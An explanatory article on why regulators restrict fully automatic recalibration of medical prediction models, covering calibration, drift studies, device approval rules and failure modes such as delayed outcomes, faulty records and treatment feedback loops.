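# Why regulation restricts fully automatic recalibration of medical AI models

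## What does it mean to recalibrate a clinical model automatically?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will develop one. Clinicians use such models to prioritise patients, for example by identifying who on a ward may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or whose ovarian tumour needs a cancer surgeon. Developers fit a model to the records of past patients. Patients, tests and treatments then change, and the model's probabilities can stop matching how often the disease actually occurs. Recalibration corrects the probabilities of a model already in use without rebuilding it, usually by adjusting one or two numbers.

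Software can make that correction itself whenever new data arrive, without anyone approving each change. If the model is a medical device, the law in several jurisdictions makes this hard or impossible. The usual alternative is scheduled recalibration, in which a correction is prepared at set intervals or after an alarm, and goes live only after a person approves it.

### From risk score to alert

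Using a risk estimate to make a decision requires a decision threshold, also called the operating point, which is the score above which the software alerts or classifies a patient as positive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be based on medical harms and benefits, and that searching for the statistically "best" cut-off is a mistake. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumour. In discussions about ADNEX, clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%.

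With a threshold in place, one can count successes and errors. In a study of 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, ADNEX at 10% flagged 578 women. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 a benign one. Three measures follow:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves alone: 296 of 460, or 64%.
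- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease: 414 of 578, or 72%.

Predictive value is closer than sensitivity or specificity to what a nurse or doctor wants to know when an alert appears, because it is conditional on the alert rather than on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet.

Two further properties, discrimination and calibration, describe the risk estimates before a threshold is applied. Discrimination is the extent to which patients with the disease get higher estimates than patients without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher estimate than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If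 a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome.

A model can rank patients well and still overestimate or underestimate their risk, an error that the AUROC cannot detect. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon et al., 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, using results from 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But because Framingham overestimated risk, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment at the traditional threshold of 20%, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

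### Four changes to a deployed model

People speak loosely of "updating" a model, and the word covers changes of very different size.

The smallest change is to move the threshold for triggering an alert. Each patient's estimated risk stays the same. A woman with a predicted risk of 8% triggers an alert at a threshold of 5% but not at 10%. Moving the threshold therefore changes who gets flagged without changing the model's calibration.

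Correcting the intercept, or the intercept and the slope together, works on the estimates. Both corrections use log-odds, written logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and both fit one formula, which *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* sets out in full:

logit(p_new) = a + b · logit(p_old)

Here a is the calibration intercept and b the calibration slope. A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Correcting only the intercept keeps b at 1 and shifts every patient's log-odds by the same amount. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, reserves this for cases where the outcome seems to have become more or less common. Correcting the slope as well adjusts predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average. A slope below 1 lowers high risks and raises low ones, which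 is the usual remedy for overfitting, where a model has been fitted to random noise in its development data.

As long as b is positive, the formula keeps all patients in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change. Recalibration can make a model's probabilities match observed rates, but it doesn't make the model better at telling sick patients from well ones.

Retraining re-estimates the model's internal weights and may add new predictors. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows how this differs from recalibration by applying three kinds of update to one model of success in fertility treatment. Updating the intercept changed only the intercept, from −0.995 to −0.983. Correcting the intercept and slope multiplied all the weights by roughly 0.745, so the weight on treatment type fell from 0.216 to 0.161. Refitting changed that weight to −0.006, which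 nearly removes treatment type from the prediction, and reversed the sign of the weight on male infertility. Such changes can alter how couples rank by predicted chance of success.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting also tends to need more data, because there are more parameters to estimate. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* added no predictors, on the grounds that doing so comes close to developing a new model, which would need to be externally validated again. Strictly, "recalibration" refers only to correcting the intercept and slope.

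### A sepsis alert when sepsis becomes rarer

A hypothetical hospital runs a sepsis alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 10,000 patients a month. At first, 5% of the patients have sepsis. The alert catches 400 of the 500 septic patients and also fires for 950 of the 9,500 others, so its positive predictive value is 400 out of 1,350, or 29.6%.

Then prevalence falls to 2%, while the model and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It now correctly flags 160 of 200 patients with sepsis and incorrectly flags 980 of 9,800 without it. Its positive predictive value has dropped to 14.0%, so nurses find sepsis in about one in seven of the patients it flags, down from three in ten.

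This is a pure prevalence shift: septic patients look just as septic patients did before, the other patients look as they did, and only the mix has changed. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call it label shift and give seasonal flu as an example. The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A patient's odds of sepsis are the odds in the whole population multiplied by the weight of that patient's own signs and test results. That weight has not changed. Only the starting odds have, so every patient's log-odds should move by the same amount:

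a = logit(0.02) − logit(0.05) = −3.89 + 2.94 ≈ −0.95, with b = 1

A patient whose predicted risk was 20% has log-odds of −1.39. Subtracting 0.95 gives about −2.34, which is a risk of 8.8%. *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* made this kind of correction to a children's triage model, re-estimating the intercept with a logarithmic correction factor and using data from two Kenyan hospitals.

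So far this is arithmetic that a computer can do unattended. The difficulty is with the alerts, because a decision rule tuned at one prevalence may not hold at another, according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). To calculate the effect at the imaginary hospital, we must also assume that scores follow a bell curve of equal width in septic and non-septic patients. The original threshold then corresponds to a predicted risk of 7.7%, and the hospital has the following options.

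| Situation | Alert fires at | Sensitivity | True alerts | False alerts | Septic patients missed | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence 5% | 7.7% | 80% | 400 | 950 | 100 | 29.6% |
| Prevalence 2%, nothing changed | 7.7% (uncorrected) | 80% | 160 | 980 | 40 | 14.0% |
| Prevalence 2%, intercept corrected | 7.7% (corrected) | 65% | 131 | 412 | 69 | 24.1% |
| Prevalence 2%, intercept corrected and threshold raised | 10.9% (corrected) | 59% | 117 | 279 | 83 | 29.6% |

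In the third row, nobody changed the threshold, yet the alert misses 29 more septic patients a month than it would have without the correction. A patient who used to score 15% now scores 6.4% and falls below the threshold. Correcting the probabilities changes who gets flagged whenever the threshold stays at the same level of risk. The effect was reversed for ADNEX, which had underestimated risk in the 894 women, with 23% more malignant tumours than predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated it, sensitivity rose, while specificity and predictive value fell.

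Getting predictive value back to 29.6% costs more still. The threshold has to rise to a corrected risk of 10.9%, and the alert then misses 83 of 200 septic patients instead of 40. In exchange, false alerts fall from 980 to 279. (The hospital could produce exactly the same alerts by leaving the estimates alone and raising the threshold to 24%, but then the screen would go on showing 20% for a patient whose real risk is 8.8%.)

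Whether that trade is good depends on how bad a missed case of sepsis is compared with an unnecessary trip to the bedside, which statistics alone can't determine. On the decision-theoretic view, a threshold of 7.7% implies that one true alert is worth about twelve false ones. Sepsis is no less dangerous when it is rarer, so the hospital should keep the threshold and accept the resulting predictive value. A ward sister might reply that if six out of seven alerts are false, staff will stop responding, and a sensitivity of 80% will no longer mean that they catch 80% of cases. Both are clinical arguments, but if a program resets the threshold automatically every month, no clinician weighs them before it changes.

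Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *An explainable streaming early identification model for early neurological deterioration*, built a bedside warning model for stroke patients and suggest regularly re-estimating its threshold from recent local cases, though they have not yet tested this prospectively. They chose the original threshold by maximising the F1 score, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Van Calster and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures, and F1 was the only one to fail both of their criteria, partly because it does not properly account for the harm each kind of error causes. Repeating that optimisation every month would keep trading missed deteriorations against false alarms without estimating the harm of either.

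### Degrees of automation

Keeping a model calibrated involves four tasks: detecting miscalibration, working out a correction, checking it, and putting it into use. Software can do any of them.

Automatic monitoring compares predictions with outcomes and raises an alarm when they differ too much. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) describes a test that keeps only four running totals for each risk group, so adding a new patient means updating one group without reopening old records. In simulations, the test detected a model with a slope of 0.8 in 99% of runs after 2,000 patients, and it raised a false alarm for a well-calibrated model about 5% of the time. An alarm is only a reason to investigate. The test result doesn't give the size or direction of the error, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that even a trivial error becomes statistically significant in a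 very large sample. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Automatic proposal means that software computes the candidate correction. For an intercept and slope, this is a routine regression. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* also automates the choice of correction, using a fixed sequence of statistical tests to decide whether to leave the model alone, correct the intercept, correct the intercept and slope, or refit the model. AI agents can now build whole medical models unaided, but *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) examined four such agents and found probability calibration in only 2% to 22% of their experiments. When relying on an agent for proposals, it therefore helps to ask for calibration explicitly.

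In automatic testing, software accepts or rejects the candidate. The obvious rule is to accept any update that scores better than the current model on validation data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested that rule on five collections of datasets, and between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates the rule accepted were no improvement on data held out from the start. Among accepted updates that had raised the validation score by half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that had raised it by more than two points. Choosing the best of many candidates and then judging it on the same data favors candidates that scored well by chance.

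Sunaryono's alternative chooses the candidate on one part of the data, judges it on another, and accepts it only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a minimum margin. False improvements fell to 1.7% or less in every collection, and from 20% to none in twelve clinical tasks. The tests were all retrospective, and the final check used held-back data from the same datasets. The results are good evidence that software can screen out updates that only look better by chance, but much weaker evidence about how well an accepted update will work on future patients.

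Automatic release puts the accepted correction into use, and it is the step that removes the human decision. If a hospital automated the monitoring, the proposal and the testing but had a statistician approve the result each month, that would be scheduled recalibration. The FDA makes the same distinction. The National Law Review reports that the agency calls a modification automatic, or "continuous learning", when software implements it, and manual when it involves steps that need human input, review or a decision.

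Regulators also use the term "locked model" for a model that gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version. The manufacturer (the party legally responsible for the device) can still release a new version every month. RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory specialists, contrasts locked models with models that keep learning while in use. Its example is software that adjusts the dose of a Parkinson's drug as the patient's disease progresses, within limits the manufacturer has set.

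The handbook also describes an intermediate arrangement, in which a local copy of the model learns in the background and a clinician or service engineer inspects the result before it goes live. They can also restore an earlier state or the factory settings. Under all of these arrangements, the user may be able to change the operating point separately, so a locked model can still have an adjustable threshold.

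### What a regulator approves

Automatic recalibration is legally difficult because device approval applies to a particular version of a product. The manufacturer tests that version, submits the evidence and receives permission to sell it. If the product later changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. Manufacturers can document some small changes internally, but others need fresh review before they reach patients. In the United States, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that a change which could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally needs a new submission, unless it falls under a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes such a plan as a set of planned modifications that the agency reviews in advance. In the European Union, independent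 organisations called notified bodies review most higher-risk devices and certify them under EU law. A draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), has no legal force but takes the same approach. It recommends continuous monitoring for drift, and then recalibration or retraining where necessary "with appropriate regulatory approval". A locked model fits this system easily because the version in use is the one that was approved. A model that releases its own corrections differs from the approved version after the first correction, so a regulator has to have accepted the whole range of possible corrections beforehand.

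## How fast do clinical models drift, and how much does updating help?

Drift is a change over time in patients, data or clinical practice that alters a model's performance. Without updates, a model usually still ranks patients about as well as it did at first, but its predicted probabilities become wrong, most often too high. Some models keep performing well for years, while others fail within weeks. Updating recovers much of the lost calibration, and in most studies frequent updates were not needed.

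### What makes a model drift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the view of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines and devices regulator. It sorts drift by which part of the data has changed. If X is a patient's recorded characteristics and y is the outcome, the change can be in the mix of patients, P(X), the frequency of the outcome, P(y), or the risk of a patient with given characteristics, P(y|X). These categories overlap. When sepsis became rarer at the imaginary hospital, both P(y) and each patient's risk fell. A change in P(X) alone doesn't harm calibration if the model is right about every kind of patient, but models seldom are.

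The mix of patients and symptoms that hospitals saw changed abruptly in early 2020. One sepsis model produced 43% more alerts and was temporarily shut down as a result, according to Davis, Dorn and colleagues in *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025). Outcome prevalence also changed among US veterans in primary care. The share who died or entered hospital within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0% between 2017 and 2021, according to Kolla, Linn and colleagues in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025). New treatments and vaccines can lower the risk of patients whose recorded characteristics are the same. Early diagnostic models for covid-19 had no variable for vaccination, so their performance changed once vaccines arrived.

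Measurements can shift while the patients stay the same. If a laboratory adopts an assay that reads slightly high, every risk estimate that depends on that test shifts too. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a software update to mammography equipment that changed the images slightly, after which an unaltered AI model began recalling three times as many women. Changes in record coding have a similar effect. A model developed on diagnoses from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases may give different results in a hospital that uses the tenth, because some definitions differ. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) recalibrates its mortality model every year, and *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* lists coding among the reasons.

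### How quickly calibration is lost

The best-known early study also used VA records. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) fitted seven models of hospital-acquired kidney injury to admissions from 2003, then tested each on the next nine years. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) reports that all the models drifted, though random forests and neural networks drifted less than regressions.

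A model's error can become very large. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The prediction went from about 1.4 times the actual death rate to 2.7 times. Better surgery and aftercare would explain why fewer patients died even as their predicted risk rose, although these figures can't prove it.

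*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) also found that a model lost calibration while still ranking people by risk almost as well as before. The model predicted severe tooth loss and was built on 2016 survey data. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were 21% fewer cases than it predicted.

Drift does not always grow steadily. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from 14 survey answers given by American students in 2015 and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. The score identifies suicide attempts in the past year and is used for research, not clinical care. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860. Reported attempts were 17% below the predicted number in 2017, 8% below in 2019, 2% above in 2021 and 10% below in 2023.

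In 2023, an automatic correction for prevalence alone, as in the sepsis example, would have made the score's predictions worse. Attempts had risen from 8.6% of students in 2015 to 9.5%, so the correction would have raised every student's log-odds by about 0.11. But the score was already too high, and the log-odds needed lowering by about 0.15. Students' other answers had changed so much that the score predicted a rise of 1.9 percentage points, about twice the actual rise. Recalibration that compares predictions with outcomes would have lowered the log-odds instead.

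The best evidence for a tool in use comes from Kolla and colleagues, who studied the VA's Care Assessment Needs score. The score ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of death or hospital admission within 90 days. The researchers found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. After the pandemic began, the AUROC remained stable, but by 2021 the predicted probabilities were inaccurate in the highest-risk groups. Among the top-scoring tenth, positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

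Most of that fall came from the drop in prevalence, and the score became hardly any worse at identifying who would have the outcome. A rule that flags the top tenth flags the same number of people however many are about to fall ill. In 2016 the flagged group contained 48% of the veterans who went on to have the outcome. Had that share stayed the same, the drop in prevalence alone would have lowered predictive value to 14.4%.

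Drift can also be much faster, or absent. *Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality* reports that QCOVID, a covid-19 risk model from 2020, predicted deaths well through the end of April but was miscalibrated for people at high risk in May and June. Ma and colleagues cite a suicide-risk study covering about 13.1 million later visits, in which discrimination and calibration both held and redeveloping the model every year gave no consistent advantage.

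### Five ways to maintain a lung transplant model

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tests how much updating helps and how often it is needed. It examines a US model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant and helps decide who receives donor lungs. The model came into use in 2005, and its next two updates were in 2010 and 2015. The study estimates what effect more frequent updates would have had.

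The starting model came from 2,853 transplants in 2007 to 2009, after which 17.8% of patients died within a year. The test period, 2010 to 2015, had 10,948 transplants and a death rate of 13.2%. Each quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The study compared five strategies:

- leave the model alone
- correct the intercept
- correct the intercept and slope
- refit all 15 parameters
- let a series of statistical tests choose among these options each time, a "closed testing procedure" that Vergouwe (2017) had proposed

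The model was updated every one, two, four or eight quarters, using all the data since the previous update. It was then tested on the next group of patients. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival). Lower scores are better. The table gives the two extremes; a calibration slope of 1 is ideal.

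| Strategy | Brier score, quarterly updates | Brier score, updates every two years | Calibration slope, quarterly updates | Calibration slope, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.02 | 0.57 |

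The study concludes that every kind of updating was better than none. This is true of recalibration at every interval but hard to accept for quarterly refitting. Quarterly refitting gave the same Brier score as the untouched model to three decimals, the difference was not statistically significant, and the calibration slope of 0.02 means that the predictions had become far too extreme. Sixty deaths are too few to estimate 15 parameters. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had the large rise in creatinine (a marker of kidney function) that the model uses as a predictor, so its weight could not be estimated from those quarters' data.

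More data fixed most of this. When the study kept the updates quarterly but widened the data window from one quarter to eight, refitting reached a Brier score of 0.113 and a slope of 0.76, matching intercept correction. The recalibration strategies had a Brier score of 0.113 regardless of the window, but widening it improved the slope for the two-number correction from 0.77 to 0.92.

The interval between updates made only a small difference to recalibration. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which adds up the gaps between predicted and observed deaths across risk groups, was 290 for the model without updates. Correcting the intercept reduced it to 29 with quarterly updates, 39 with yearly updates and 70 with updates every two years. Yearly updates therefore achieved 96% of the reduction that quarterly updates did, and updates every two years achieved 84%.

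These gains come from a weak model, with an AUROC of about 0.60 with or without recalibration. Giving every patient the same 13.2% risk would have produced a Brier score of 0.115, better than the original model's and close to those of the recalibrated models. So recalibration helped almost entirely by correcting the average predicted risk. The quarterly schedule also could not have been used in practice, because the first update used the one-year outcomes of patients transplanted in early 2010 and was tested on patients transplanted that spring, before most of those outcomes could be known.

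Ma and colleagues also found an advantage for small corrections when they gave each method 250 new survey records, which included only 19 to 27 suicide attempts. Refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and correcting the intercept did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. In 2021, when the old score was already well calibrated, updating on small samples mostly added noise.

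### Do updates have to be continuous?

If yearly correction does nearly as well as quarterly correction, continuous updating would add little for a model like this one. Davis and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a much larger population. They used VA operations from 2013 to train models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, then followed 1.57 million more operations through 2023. Software tracked calibration continuously and triggered an update only when it detected a deterioration. Over ten years, the mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

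Those corrections were unevenly spaced. The readmission model needed two in 2014, one each in 2017 and 2018, two in 2020 and none afterwards. A fixed annual schedule would have been too late in some years and unnecessary in others, and the 2017 kidney-injury study had already recommended responding to rapid drift instead of relying only on annual or biannual updates. In *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020) compared updating guided by statistical tests with annual refitting and with no updating. The tests mostly indicated occasional recalibration, and the resulting predictions were better calibrated than under either alternative. These findings support continuous monitoring much more than continuous change.

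Retraining did improve forecasts in a simulation based on a children's emergency department in Perth, Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 visits to simulate five years of forecasting how many children would need a bed. The department admitted about 38 a day. The forecast was wrong by an average of 2.6 beds a day with weekly retraining, 2.7 with monthly, 4.1 with yearly and 7.7 with none. Monthly and weekly retraining did not differ significantly, but every interval longer than a month was significantly worse than weekly.

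The interval can therefore matter, but this study retrained whole models and did not test intercept correction alone, which might have recovered much of the loss at longer intervals. Perth also had unusually favourable conditions for fast updating, because the department soon learns whether a child was admitted. Outcomes take 30 days for the surgical models, 90 days for the VA's score and a year for the transplant model. Tanner (2024) tested updating over ten years on a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, and both scheduled and triggered updates performed better than no updates. Software could adjust such a model every night, but the newest complete outcomes would still come from patients assessed five years earlier.

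The reliability of a correction also depends on the number of outcomes used to estimate it. The standard error of a new intercept is roughly 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), for n patients with an average risk of p. In a month there are about 152 lung transplant patients and 20 deaths, so the standard error is 0.24 and the 95% margin is about ±0.47. That margin is larger than the entire fall in mortality from 17.8% to 13.2%, which is a shift of 0.35 in log-odds. Monthly corrections based on the latest month alone would therefore have mostly reflected random variation. The imaginary sepsis hospital, with 10,000 patients and 200 cases a month, could estimate its intercept to within ±0.2 and needed a shift of 0.95, so a monthly correction is quite reasonable there.

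Speed matters most when drift is sudden. A yearly review comes too late for women recalled unnecessarily the week after a scanner update. But an immediate alarm would help more than an immediate recalibration, because in that first week there are few confirmed outcomes from which to estimate a correction, while the hospital's technicians may know exactly what changed.

### Drift that recalibration cannot repair

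Recalibration treats all patients with the same original score alike, so it can't correct an error that differs between them. Suppose a model without a vaccination variable gives two patients a 20% risk, but their true risks are now 20% for the unvaccinated patient and 4% for the vaccinated one. If the two kinds of patient are equally common, recalibration moves both predictions to 12%, which is correct on average but wrong for each patient. *Learning from drops*, a review of blood-based cancer testing, therefore recommends modest recalibration when the model's ranking of patients is intact, and re-estimating the predictors' effects when their links with the outcome have changed substantially.

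In Perth those links did change, including the one between triage priority and admission. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and recalibration could not have restored it. Weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838. In the VA surgical study, recalibration stabilised the predicted probabilities of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore the share of patients the models classified correctly at a fixed threshold.

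Recalibration also does not help where staff act on a patient's rank. The VA's score is a percentile, and Kolla and colleagues note that correcting the underlying probabilities may therefore not be the right remedy. The same tenth of veterans would still rank highest, with the same proportion of false positives. To reduce that proportion, the VA would have to flag fewer people or build a model that ranks them better.

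Changes in measurement and coding need more care, because a recalibration may appear to work when it has not. After the mammography update, Rotalinti and colleagues call for separate decision thresholds for each software version. If only half the hospitals in a network have installed the update, a single network-wide correction will be wrong for both halves. And if a hospital starts recording only severe cases as sepsis, the observed rate falls and recalibration lowers everyone's predicted risk, even though patients are as ill as before. The calibration statistics will still look excellent, because they are calculated from the same records.

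## What can go wrong when a model recalibrates itself?

Automatic recalibration relies on recent outcome records to estimate how much risk patients faced. Those records may be too few, incomplete or wrong, or they may reflect treatment that the model prompted. Statistical methods can limit the damage from random noise. They can also stop a long series of small updates from adding up to a serious decline in the model's performance, as long as the patient population stays stable. The harder problem is that these methods can't detect when an outcome record means something other than what the software assumes.

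### Too few outcomes

The simplest check of calibration is the ratio of observed events, O, to expected events, E. If events are independent and fairly rare, the standard error of ln(O/E) is about 1/√O. With 25 observed events, the standard error is 0.2, so the 95% interval runs from 32% below the estimated ratio to 48% above it. Narrowing the interval to about 10% either way requires nearly 400 events.

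Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and software rescales its predictions after every 25 events to make the predicted number of events match the observed number. About one update in three will wrongly raise or lower everyone's predicted risk by roughly 20% or more.

The standard remedy is to apply only part of the apparent correction. If real drift between updates typically has a standard deviation of τ on the log scale, and O is the number of observed events, the best share to apply is τ² / (τ² + 1/O). With τ at 0.1 and 25 events, the share is one fifth, so an apparent excess of 40% raises predictions by only 7%. With 400 events, the share is four fifths. Partial correction works well against noise, but it also slows the response when the risk really has jumped.

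### Outcomes that arrive late

When a model predicts readmission within 30 days, its prediction for a patient who went home yesterday can't be fully checked today. Readmissions also become known sooner than non-readmissions, because a readmission on day three is recorded that day, while a patient who isn't readmitted can be confirmed as a non-readmission only on day 30.

Software that counts "not readmitted so far" as "not readmitted" will underestimate the risk of readmission. For example, a hospital might discharge the same number of patients every day, with 15% of them returning at an even rate over the next 30 days. Among patients discharged in the past 30 days, only half of the eventual readmissions have happened, so the recorded rate is 7.5%. A nightly recalibration on those patients would lower everyone's log-odds by 0.78, and a patient with a real risk of 20% would appear to have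 a risk of about 10%.

The safeguard is to use only patients whose 30 days are complete, though the newest evidence is then a month old. Survival analysis can also use partial follow-up, if the usual timing of readmissions hasn't changed.

Some outcomes never become known for certain. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a blood test for early cancer whose reference standard was a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. Some patients may never get a definite diagnosis, doctors may apply different definitions, and the test result will probably influence what patients and doctors do next.

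### Records that are wrong

A fault in a data feed can look like an improvement in patients' health. Suppose a software interface at the imaginary sepsis hospital, where 5% of patients have sepsis, loses half of the confirmed diagnoses for a month. The recorded rate falls to 2.5%, and the automatic correction lowers every patient's predicted log-odds by 0.72. A patient whose real risk is 12% now gets a prediction of about 6%, which is below the alert threshold of 7.7%, so no alert fires.

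Checking the feed, for example by comparing the number of diagnoses received with the laboratory's own count, is more useful than limiting the size of any single correction. When sepsis really did fall from 5% to 2% in the earlier example, the right correction was 0.95, and a limit tight enough to block the fault would have blocked that correction too.

Recalibration can go wrong even when every record is correct, because the definition of the outcome can change. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, gives the example of sepsis. Developers had trained models, including the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, on a definition based on signs of inflammation. In 2016, international guidelines changed to a definition based on organ dysfunction, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. A self-recalibrating model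 would have adjusted its probabilities to the new definition without anyone deciding that the alert should detect a different condition. It would also have ranked patients as before, because recalibration can't change the ranking.

Monitoring can easily miss a change in the link between patients' data and their outcomes when the patients look the same as before. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this outside medicine, on requests to a virtual assistant. Comparing old and new inputs gave no usable signal. Within 2,000 probes, monitoring caught a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time. Fresh labels helped, but at a 5% shift the system could restore its precision only by answering about half as many requests.

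### Feedback loops

Even accurate records can mislead when a model changes treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to a high score by giving fluids and hydrocortisone. When this keeps the patient's blood pressure from dropping, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

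Suppose that each month a hospital sees 1,000 patients who have a 40% risk of septic shock if nobody intervenes, and 9,000 who have a 5% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly. An alert fires when the predicted risk is above 20%, and prompt treatment cuts the flagged patients' risk from 40% to 10%. Every month, the software recalibrates the model's intercept and slope on the previous month's outcomes.

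| Month | Predicted risk in the high-risk group | Alert and treatment | Cases of shock among the 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 400 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 100 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 400 |

After the first month, the best-fitting correction has an intercept of −2.08 and a slope of 0.29. It matches the records perfectly but switches off the alert for the patients who most need it. The usual diagnostics would not reveal this problem. A slope of 0.29 looks like severe overfitting, and the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.54, so an analyst who didn't know about the treatment would conclude that the model was poor.

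Averaging over more data removes the monthly swings but not the harm. If the software weights all outcomes since launch equally, the predicted risk falls to the 20% threshold and then hovers there. Whenever it dips below the threshold, alerts stop, more patients go into shock, and the predicted risk rises again. In the long run, high-risk patients get treatment two thirds of the time, and cases of shock average 200 a month, compared with 100 if the original model had been left unchanged.

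Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, work out the general case. Let h(ρ) be the outcome rate among patients who receive a score of ρ. A higher score brings more treatment, so h falls as ρ rises. Each update replaces the score with the outcome rate that the old score produced:

ρ_new = h(ρ_old)

The two are equal at exactly one score. If h has a slope of −1 or below at that score, successive scores end up jumping between two values, as in the table. If the response is gentle enough, the scores settle. The proof assumes that every update estimates the outcome rate perfectly and uses only the latest round of data, so these failures don't come from noise or poor modelling.

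Even if the scores settle down, the result may not be useful. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If the chance of treatment equals the predicted risk ρ, the patient's actual risk is h(ρ) = 0.5 − 0.4ρ, and successive scores run 50%, 30%, 38%, 35% before settling at about 36%. That score is perfectly calibrated, because 36% of such patients do have the outcome. But it doesn't tell a doctor the risk with treatment or the risk without it, and the doctor needs both to decide whether to treat.

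A feedback loop can also make a prediction come true. In a hypothetical case from Balcarcel's team, a hospital offers a form of heart-lung support called ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO and die, so after recalibration the model predicts a 0% chance for patients like them. Better ECMO technology might have saved some of them, but the hospital's records can't show that because none of them received it.

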